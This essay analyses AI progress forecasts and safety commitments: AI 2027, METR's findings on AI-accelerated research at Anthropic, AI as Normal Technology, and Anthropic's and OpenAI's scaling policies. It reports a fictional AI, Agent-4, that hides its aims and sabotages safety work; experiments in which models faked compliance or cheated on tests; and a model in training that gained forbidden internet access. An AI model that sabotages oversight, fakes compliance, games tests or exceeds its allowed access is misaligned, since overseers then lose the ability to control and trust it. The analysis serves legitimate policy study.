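Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the evidence is too weak to discount any of their scenarios. That was reasonable in October 2025, and it is a fair warning against planning for only one of them. But plausible scenarios can differ in likelihood, and the paper contains information that a planner could use to compare them. When asked what they expected by 2030, the experts described performance in line with slowing or continued progress. Some also thought a stall, acceleration or even superintelligence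 plausible, but the paper does not report how many held each view. Hobbs and colleagues think that new algorithms will probably bring some advance by 2030, and that larger models will probably still bring at least small gains. Both are reasons to consider a complete stall less likely than a slowdown.

Without even rough probabilities, an agency with a limited budget may divide its attention equally among the four scenarios. That treats them as equally likely, which is probably wrong. The agency could do better by identifying early signs of each scenario, as Scoblic and Tetlock propose, and changing its priorities as those signs appear. The OECD set no such triggers, so its exercise did not require a revision when METR's measurements passed the stall level in the spring of 2026.

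## AI 2027 and its critics: planning around an acceleration not yet seen

The AI Futures Project, a small American research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025, ten months before the OECD published its four trajectories. *AI 2027* describes an accelerating trajectory month by month, following a fictional company called OpenBrain from the clumsy AI assistants of mid-2025 to superintelligence at the end of 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a forecaster with an outstanding record, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it more engaging. US Vice President JD Vance appeared to refer to it in an interview the following month.

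Kokotajlo and his co-authors aimed for predictive accuracy, whereas scenario writers usually say they are not predicting anything. They considered 2027 the most likely year for the events they described, though their median dates were later. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. Over 100 people commented on the scenario. For the political parts, they drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, war games in which people play companies and governments and decide what to do as events unfold. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in August 2021, in which he got many things wrong but foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

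In the *AI 2027* scenario, Chinese spies steal one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027. By September the company relies on a much stronger model, Agent-4, and its safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging their work. The evidence is circumstantial, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind. A committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4, and the story splits there into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. The authors wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way people could stay in control from the same starting point. *AI 2027* recommends neither ending, and a later forum post, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, sums up the two as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power.

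### Research that speeds itself up

The plot depends on OpenBrain using its AI to improve its AI. Once a model can do most of the programming, the company's researchers can try more ideas and build a better model sooner, which then takes over more of the research. AI 2027 expresses this effect as a multiplier, which is 10 if OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would have made in ten weeks without AI.

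| Date in the scenario | Multiplier for algorithmic research |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | 3 |
| March 2027, when AI surpasses the best human programmers | 4 |
| June 2027 | 10 |
| August 2027 | 25 |
| September 2027, when AI surpasses the best human researchers | 50 |

Overall progress speeds up less than this, because the authors attribute about half of it to better algorithms and half to growth in computing power, which continues at its normal rate. With a multiplier of m, overall progress is therefore about

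½ + ½ × m

times its usual speed. When m is 10, that gives 5.5, which the authors round to 5.

"AI 2027" also allows for bottlenecks. In its scenario, OpenBrain has AI programmers in March 2027 equivalent to 50,000 of the best human ones, each working 30 times as fast, but its algorithmic research only quadruples in speed because experiments still need computing power. The paper forecasts diminishing returns too. If human researchers would have exhausted an approach in five to ten years, AI working 100 times as fast would exhaust it in three to five weeks.

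### Where the extrapolation stops

AI 2027 bases its forecast up to the end of 2026 heavily on extending straight lines, and calls what follows much less predictable. By its estimate, the events of 2027 could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower than in the story, so they might take ten weeks or five years. The table lists the main steps and the support for each in April 2025.

| Step | Support at the time |
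|---|---|
| Larger data centres and better benchmark scores until the end of 2026 | Measured trends |
| AI that can do all of OpenBrain's programming by March 2027 | METR's task horizon, if its doublings kept getting shorter |
| Research at 10 to 50 times its normal speed | Estimates of how long people would need for each advance and how much AI would help |
| An AI that hides its aims and sabotages safety work | Experiments in which models faked compliance or cheated on tests |
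| Theft of a model, and a government share in running the company | War games and expert opinion |

The third step is an unprecedented change in a rate, so a planner can watch for it in the data. The last two steps are new kinds of event. The war games may show how informed people would respond if an AI company's safety team raised the alarm, but players cannot show how an AI more capable than themselves would behave. AI 2027 compares this to predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

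### How 2025 and 2026 turned out

AI 2027 gave dates and numbers, so its predictions could be checked. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, graded its predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They estimated in February 2026 that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The worst miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. They had expected the best score to rise from 72 to 85 per cent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. OpenAI's annual revenue was slightly higher than forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months late.

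The headline figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 concerned computing power. That choice is reasonable, and they published the spreadsheet so others can check it.

Most of the descriptive passages were accurate. As the scenario predicted, AI assistants that order food or book travel struggled to find users in 2025, while coding agents spread quickly among programmers. But in the scenario OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months, whereas the real gap between the leading American companies was two months at most. The scenario also has China bringing its AI research under state control in mid-2026, and the authors saw no sign of that.

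They used the grade to calculate new dates. The scenario's takeoff begins at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the pace, those 21 months become 32, so the takeoff would begin in late 2027 and reach superintelligence in mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they put the takeoff between mid-2028 and mid-2030. This assumes that the steps after 2026 will run late by the same proportion as those before it. But a grade for 2025 tests the extrapolated trends and provides very little evidence about whether AI research will speed itself up.

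In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. By then it had dropped old predictions from the calculation, including the least accurate, which were the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the increase may come from leaving those out.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have also changed their forecasts several times. Kokotajlo's forecasts use different milestones, so the dates below show the direction of his changes better than their size. "Strong AGI" means AI that matches top humans at virtually everything people can do, while being faster and cheaper. A company has an "automated coder" when it would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming, and a "superhuman AI researcher" when the same is true of its whole research staff.

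| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Strong AGI | 2028 |
| Later in 2025 | Strong AGI | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Automated coder | late 2029 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

When the dates moved later, sceptics felt vindicated. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, citing The Guardian, quotes Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, as saying that people were beginning to notice the enormous inertia of the real world. The psychologist Gary Marcus had already dismissed AI 2027 as a work of fiction. Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. But all the dates in the table fall well within a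 ten-year plan, so these revisions matter less to a planner than whether the acceleration will happen at all.

### The curve behind the dates

The main technical weakness of AI 2027's forecast is that its date for automated programming depends on an acceleration that the data could neither confirm nor rule out. AI 2027 extended METR's task horizon and assumed that each doubling would take less time than the one before, as in the OECD's accelerating scenario. On that assumption, AI would complete tasks that take people years, with 80 per cent reliability, by March 2027. If the doubling time instead stayed at four months, GPT-5's 80 per cent horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025 would grow to only about 12 hours by then.

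AI 2027's own models differ almost as much. In the original model, a typical path that keeps pace with the scenario reaches an 80 per cent horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. In the model that replaced it, a path drawn to match the same scenario reaches about a year. AI 2027's team also found that the graph published with the scenario showed the wrong curve. By early 2026, the measured horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace expected from that curve and 1.04 times the pace expected from the corrected one, so the same measurements could be used to call AI 2027 too fast or about right.

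In August the AI Futures Project conceded that disagreements over the curve lead to "vastly different predictions", and that it was unclear whether any finite horizon would amount to full automation of coding. It therefore gave most weight to a different measure, how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. If programmers work u times as fast with AI, then in the simplest version of the new model u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that u was 2, that u − 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a u of 20. On these estimates, u − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in the spring of 2028.

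The result is less sensitive than the old one. The date would move to the spring of 2029 if programmers were working only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, or to early 2030 if u − 1 doubled every ten months. The inputs are weaker than the method, because they come largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff. The median answer was 1.25 with one model, and the average was 4 with another seven months later, but the earlier survey covered only some of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool. Programmers can also misjudge how AI affects their speed, as the trial of experienced developers cited by the OECD showed. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought this was too low because enthusiasts were less willing to take part.

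Kokotajlo was struck that estimates based on the speed-up, revenue and task horizon all gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledged that they might have leaned towards what they already believed. In 2025 Lifland simply added more than a year to the model's date to allow for mistakes he could not identify, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

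### What METR found at Anthropic

By late 2026 there was direct evidence about the step that nobody had observed when AI 2027 came out. The estimate that Anthropic's capability index was growing 1.9 times as fast as before comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff also interviewed about fifteen employees and looked at results for the company's unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

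The estimate is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analytical choices, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR also warned that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison years. METR treated informal polls in which Anthropic's employees reported working up to 12 times as fast as very weak evidence.

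Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but said that explaining the cause of the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster. He may be right, but the redactions leave a government relying on METR's judgement for one of the most important numbers in its plan.

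Other estimates fall short of a sustained doubling. Anthropic's reports on the recent models Claude Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.5 or more and at 1.7, respectively. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone would be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and an otherwise unchanged rate. A one-off jump worth a year's progress and a doubled rate produce the same total progress over one year, but only the doubled rate would put the company a further year ahead by the end of the second. The evidence favours a faster rate once the unreleased models are included, but outsiders cannot examine those models.

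Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) tested AI 2027 against METR's figures in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone has raised the pace to about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7 times. They calculate that this is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario's own rule of thumb gives a smaller lead, because overall progress of 1.7 requires a multiplier of 2.4 for algorithmic research, which OpenBrain reaches around the turn of 2027, a month or two after METR's measurement. If the figure for all developers is the right one and AI's share is the same, the research multiplier is only about 1.6. OpenBrain passes that level around the middle of 2026, so actual progress would be several months behind the scenario.

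Lifland and colleagues had not expected this. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts gave less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. The methods in their update give dates for the AI researcher from February 2027 to mid-2028, but several rely on the same METR estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation, writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds.

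Whether the speedup will compound is still unknown. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next twelve months, though it had little confidence in that finding. Anthropic's researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant. A company can become much faster that way, but the remaining work may be work that AI does badly, such as deciding which experiments are worth running.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative

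Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published AI as Normal Technology in the same month as AI 2027. The essay rejects AI 2027's central expectation and argues that AI will change the economy gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to automate most of today's cognitive work in the long run, but they also expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years.

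These critics think benchmarks leave out much of what makes a job difficult. An AI that can fix every problem in a programming test may still be unable to replace a programmer. Even when a system is good enough, an organisation has to find out whether it is reliable, reorganise the work around it and decide who is responsible for mistakes. The critics also think the most general abilities will come from long use in the real world, which a company cannot speed up by running more experiments in its data centre. If they are right, progress after AI automates AI research will soon be limited by how quickly organisations can adopt AI and learn from using it.

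Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distrust policies designed to contain a superintelligence. Restricting powerful models to a few licensed companies, for example, would concentrate power and leave fewer people able to build defences, even if no superintelligence appeared. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening hospitals, computer networks and public institutions to withstand harm from many sources. Their complaint resembles Nordmann's about remote futures, but they also explain why they expect this one to stay remote. But resilience takes years to build, and AI 2027 puts superintelligence only nine months after the automated programmer. On that timeline, a government that waited to see which view was right would have little time to build any.

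Events since then have supported parts of both views. General-purpose assistants did not catch on in 2025, and OpenAI's agents had modest success rates on the company's own research, both of which fit slow diffusion. A commenter in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* recalls Narayanan saying that he would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. But business spending on AI has grown much faster than most people expected. In a survey about 2025, forecasters underestimated the leading companies' combined revenue by about half, and Anthropic's revenue grew roughly tenfold a year for several years. This growth is evidence against slow adoption, but transformation could still be slow, because revenue can rise quickly while most jobs stay the same.

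METR's report is the more serious challenge. Narayanan and Kapoor have written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it designs its own successors. That has not happened yet at Anthropic, where people still direct the research, but a company whose progress nearly doubles because of AI has moved some way towards it.

### What the two groups agree on

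At a workshop in July 2025, members of the two groups spent two days looking for short-term predictions on which they strongly disagreed, but found none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who took part, then drafted a joint statement with members of both groups. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, gives their shared expectations for the rest of the decade. They thought AI might soon surpass experts on nearly all existing benchmarks and still be unable to book a flight reliably in 2029. They also thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, but that if it arrived within a decade, AI would no longer be a normal technology.

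The policy proposals they share are more useful to a planner, since people with such different expectations seldom recommend the same thing. Both groups think that making AI act as its developers intend is an unsolved problem, and they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned. Both want independent audits, whistleblower protection, and governments with enough technical staff to follow the industry. They agree that AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems, which for the electricity network company means keeping people in charge of the switches. They also agree that a rapid, secret acceleration inside an AI company would be dangerous, and that governments should watch for one. METR's investigation is an early attempt at such monitoring, though METR needed an invitation from the company it investigated and could publish only what that company allowed.

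These are good candidates for robust policies, but the statement does not examine how they would work in each future. The list omits a pause in development, which Lifland and colleagues now consider urgent. The shared forecasts also look less secure. The two groups had agreed that before strong AGI, automating parts of AI research would speed up progress "but not dramatically so". Cotra explains that Anthropic's safety policy counts a doubling of pace due to AI as dramatic. Lifland and colleagues also now think it quite possible that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, so they no longer share the expectation that it will take until 2029 or later.

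### One path or five

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, chose a broader set of futures in 2025. The five scenarios in CFG's *Advanced AI possible futures* vary two things. The first is whether automated research drives rapid growth towards fully autonomous, general-purpose AI, or progress levels off and companies build narrower systems for particular uses. The second is whether one organisation dominates development or it is spread among competitors. Each scenario divides into two paths, making ten endings. The CFG team drafted the scenarios with help from outside experts and exchanged ideas with the AI 2027 team.

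Some of CFG's futures therefore resemble AI 2027, while others have no intelligence explosion at all. The network company needs to plan with both kinds. In AI 2027, AI draws 33 gigawatts in the United States by the end of 2026, or 2.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity, and its demand keeps growing. A company that planned only for that future could build lines for data centres that never open if progress levels off. The concentration variable matters to a regulator for a similar reason. Inspectors could manage one dominant developer, but they would be of little use if dozens of groups could run equally capable systems on their own computers. CFG emphasises resilience in such a world, as Narayanan and Kapoor do, because openly available models spread both the benefits of AI and the means of misusing it.

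A single scenario is useful to policymakers partly because its errors are easier to notice than those of a set of scenarios. When progress in 2025 fell short of AI 2027, it was possible to estimate roughly by how much. A set that ranges from a plateau to an explosion will include something close to whatever happens, so it is much harder to learn from its errors. A detailed scenario also reveals decisions that a broad description would hide. An official who reads about the committee and Agent-4 has to consider what evidence would justify shutting down a country's most valuable AI system when the warning signs are ambiguous and a rival is close behind. Legislators and agencies can prepare for that decision without accepting the scenario's date for it.

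Adding detail to a story makes the whole less likely. Lifland acknowledges this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), where he defends specific hypotheses as valuable even if any one of them is improbable. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of following from the last, the whole story has about an 11 per cent chance of coming true. Tetlock's Canadian experiment suggests that readers will judge so vivid a story to be more likely than that.

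*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next scenario, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a prediction like AI 2027. In it, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway acceleration and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group has also begun to make its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically possible. That makes sense for people who hope to slow development, but it will make the forecasts harder to score. If governments intervene and no superhuman AI researcher appears in 2027, nobody will be able to say for certain whether the forecast was wrong or governments prevented the outcome by heeding the warning.

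## If-then commitments: deciding the response before the capability exists

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, in which researchers join genes from different organisms and grow them in bacteria. The group feared, for instance, that gut bacteria carrying DNA from a tumour virus might escape a laboratory and spread cancer. Nobody had seen this happen or could say how likely it was, but scientists largely complied.

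In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They ranked experiments by estimated risk and matched each rank to a level of containment, from little more than ordinary laboratory hygiene for low-risk work to sealed rooms and bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory for riskier work. A few experiments had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, turned the scheme into guidelines for its grant-holders in June 1976.

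Biologists then tested whether their fears were justified. NIH scientists put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found far less risk of infection than from the virus itself. The NIH relaxed its rules in stages from 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt or needed only the lowest level of containment. Nobody has traced an outbreak to this research, even under the looser rules, which suggests that the original rules were stricter than necessary.

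The precautions delayed research, especially on tumour viruses, and laboratories paid for secure rooms that they soon no longer needed. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene flew to a British military laboratory at Porton Down to find a room that met the standard, but failed to get the gene. These burdens were modest for protection against a possible epidemic, and they eased once the NIH was willing to revise its rules.

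AI developers would find it harder to do the same. A biologist knows before an experiment which gene will go into which bacterium, whereas a developer learns what a model can do only after training it. Most of the American biologists depended on one public funder and had no product to sell, so they lost little by waiting together. AI companies compete for customers and for hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. Containment is less dependable for AI, because a system that is good at breaking into computers could break through the barriers around it. The Asilomar meeting also left out deliberate misuse, which is a main worry about AI.

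### Anthropic's policy of 2023

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined a series of AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the containment levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. The policy was an early example of an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if an AI system reaches a stated capability.

An if-then commitment needs a capability threshold, a test, a safeguard and a deadline. One of Anthropic's thresholds for level 3 was that a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with what someone could do with a search engine or textbook. Anthropic promised to test for this at least every three months, and whenever a model's effective computing power (a measure that also counts better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The safeguards included protecting the model from theft and blocking dangerous requests.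 The deadline was when a model reached the next level. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before then.

Without a deadline, a company can go on training while it works on the safeguards, and if the test is vague, it can argue that the model has not reached the threshold.

The policy led to action in May 2025, when Anthropic applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model had crossed the threshold. It did so because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered some sophisticated insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that day, kept the wording of the promise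 not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable, but the narrower standard made that promise easier to fulfil.

### The end of the pledge to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 as keeping what had worked and making its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes recommendations for the whole industry and commits the company to a safety roadmap, risk reports and some external review. The company would now pause for lack of safeguards only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

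Anthropic mainly argued that if it stopped alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Tests had also often left it unsure whether a model was over a threshold, which made it hard to convince others of the danger. It thought no single company could provide some of the safeguards for the higher levels, such as protection against a determined government's spies.

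The last two reasons reflect what Anthropic learned from running the policy. The argument about rivals is also serious, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. It withdrew the promise as the more dangerous levels came closer, so other companies and governments have less reason to rely on its next one. Chris Painter of METR also worried that, without sharp thresholds, the danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. In Anthropic's defence, a promise it would have broken under pressure protected nobody, and outsiders can learn more from a detailed risk report than from hearing that a model is at level 3.

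A later edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. The NIH also revised its rules, but biologists could not rewrite those rules themselves and would have risked losing grants by ignoring them. GovAI notes that such company frameworks have become a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European requirements. California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, but it lets them change a framework if they publish their reasons, so it would not have kept Anthropic's pledge in place.

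Nine months after dropping the pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic moved the start of training from November to January 2027 to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others. It said it would wait longer if the safeguards were still inadequate in January. The old pledge would have required much the same, but Anthropic alone now decides what counts as adequate and can change that decision without breaking a promise.

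### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's commitments faced a harder test in 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels in each area of risk. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with "no ready precedent". In cybersecurity, a Critical model is roughly one that can attack many well-defended systems without a person guiding it.

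OpenAI described safeguards for the High level in some detail. For the Critical level, it promised to halt development until it had specified the safeguards, and said it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. A 2025 forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, called even the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance would be enough.

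In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity. In July, OpenAI agents in a security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that a forthcoming model, Astra, was at the Critical level. OpenAI confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), but judged its safeguards good enough for release. Only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber capabilities at first. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

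OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while staff strengthened the research systems, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 20 September a model in training gained limited internet access that it was not supposed to have, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* puts this stoppage at 11 days. OpenAI also held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described its use of safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular step.

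The table compares these responses with what OpenAI had written in April 2025.

| Response in 2026 | Written in advance? | Left to decide at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Naming Astra as Critical | Yes, OpenAI had defined the level | How to weigh the test results |
| Stopping development at Critical | Yes, until a safeguard standard existed | Which work had to stop |
| Safeguards for a Critical model | No | Nearly all of their content |
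| Restricting the cyber features | In outline, as one possible safeguard | Who would get access, and when |
| Pauses after the incidents | No, only a review if safeguards failed | Scope, length and conditions for restarting |

OpenAI had therefore defined the trigger in advance but only part of the response. Outsiders can't easily tell whether it carried out that part. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security controls, while other work continued. It had promised to halt until it had specified a standard, so it could end the halt by writing one. On 18 August OpenAI was still planning to revise the framework, although it had expected to do so before any model became Critical.

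The incident in July also exposed a gap in OpenAI's monitoring, which before then had not covered all the training runs and tests in which models used tools. A higher standard for Critical models would not have closed this gap, because Astra was not involved and OpenAI had not put any earlier model at the Critical level. The company had foreseen the general problem in April 2025, when it wrote that models able to get round its technical barriers could undermine its control of every other risk, and required protection against misaligned models at the High level for large-scale internal use.

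OpenAI wrote a more precise commitment after the incident. If its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. Anyone with access to the records could check whether they did. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

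When OpenAI improvised, it stopped more work than it had promised to, which was an advantage, but it had to decide under commercial pressure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, cites the competitive disadvantage caused by the September pause. It proposes capability thresholds shared by all developers, who would have to demonstrate safeguards before passing each one. Anthropic had already reached a similar view of acting alone. Both companies have an interest in sharing the burden of caution, but that does not make the proposal wrong, and a common rule would remove their main excuse for carrying on.

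### The evidence dilemma

The case for deciding on a response early starts from what the International AI Safety Report calls the evidence dilemma. In the first edition, published in 2025, about 100 experts led by Yoshua Bengio pointed out that governments often have to decide about an AI risk before they have much evidence on it. Measures taken early may prove useless or unnecessary, but if governments wait, a sudden advance may leave society unprepared or make the harm impossible to prevent. This is close to the Collingridge dilemma, but with AI the time for acting could run out before many people are using the system.

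An if-then commitment partly addresses the problem of acting on weak evidence. A government can agree on a burdensome measure now and put it into effect only if the evidence gets stronger. People may find it easier to agree on such a rule than on the size of the risk. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is fifty years away can accept a strict rule about it because they expect it to impose no burden for decades.

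Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) that demanding strong evidence before any regulation favours inaction, partly because companies control access to their models and to much of the data about how people use them. An agency that waits for proof therefore depends on the firms it might regulate. New and diffuse harms are also harder to document than familiar ones, so a high standard of proof leads officials to neglect them. They note that the tobacco industry in the 1960s and the fossil fuel industry in the 1980s used calls for more evidence to delay action.

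Those two industries make the argument look stronger than it is, because in both cases the harm was real. A fair test would also include alarms that further research showed to be false, such as some early fears about recombinant DNA. But Casper and his colleagues want the first rules to produce evidence, rather than restrict AI on suspicion. Their 15 goals for these rules include registering models, requiring independent risk assessments, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. Such rules are far less burdensome than a ban and would still be useful if the risks turned out to be small.

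Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2025) defend evidence-based policy in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* but recommend many of the same things. They argue that evidence should shape policy and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They propose encouraging companies to test models before release, requiring companies to disclose more about their safety practices, protecting outside researchers who examine models in good faith, and monitoring harm after release.

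The two groups therefore agree on most of what a government should do first. They leave open what should happen to a possibly dangerous model while the evidence is still coming in. If developers may continue until someone proves harm, they gain from every delay in the research. If they must first show that a model is safe, they have a reason to pay for good tests, but may have to hold back a harmless product for months. OpenAI's safety cases put the burden of proof on the developer, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that burden.

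### RAND's triggers

RAND's review of general AI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), discloses that language models did most of the drafting, while people directed, checked and revised the text. The review synthesizes other people's research, so its recommendations deserve attention more for their reasoning than as new evidence.

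Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around a single date. They point out that defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. Planners should choose futures that are plausible, serious and poorly covered by existing plans, and favour measures that are worthwhile in many futures, which is the aim of robust decision making. This is sensible, but an agency with a limited budget still needs rough probabilities to set its priorities, as it does with the OECD's scenarios.

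The RAND review also recommends explicit triggers for reconsidering a plan. Two examples are AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own and AI systems substantially automating more than half of AI research. Either would be a reason to revise plans that assume advanced AI is far off.

In a later chapter, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. They observe that AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown difficult benchmarks without any dramatic change in policy. They think that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that experts will dispute what it means to cross them, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Their two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger starts a review and the reviewers decide how to respond.

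But the history they cite can also support the opposite conclusion. Governments did little when AI passed the examinations partly because nobody had promised to do anything. A review can also lead to another review instead of action. A reasonable compromise is to decide the response in advance where delay would be dangerous and the action is easy to reverse, such as pausing a training run for two weeks, and to require only a review where the action is expensive or permanent.

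Sarma and colleagues also match triggers to the type of policy. They want security measures to depend on the capabilities a model has demonstrated, which means testing it before release. Help for workers can follow observed effects such as job losses, if governments have already built the systems to deliver it. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

Both of RAND's example triggers need more definition before anyone could rely on them. If "several weeks" means 80 hours of skilled human work, Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best models puts the first trigger a little over one doubling away. That is about five months if the doubling time is four months, or eight months if it is seven. But OpenAI's agents were reaching only two or three hours on the company's own research tasks, about five doublings short of the trigger, which would take 20 to 35 months.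 Whether the trigger is measured on a benchmark or on real work could move its date by more than a year, and both figures assume that succeeding half the time is enough.

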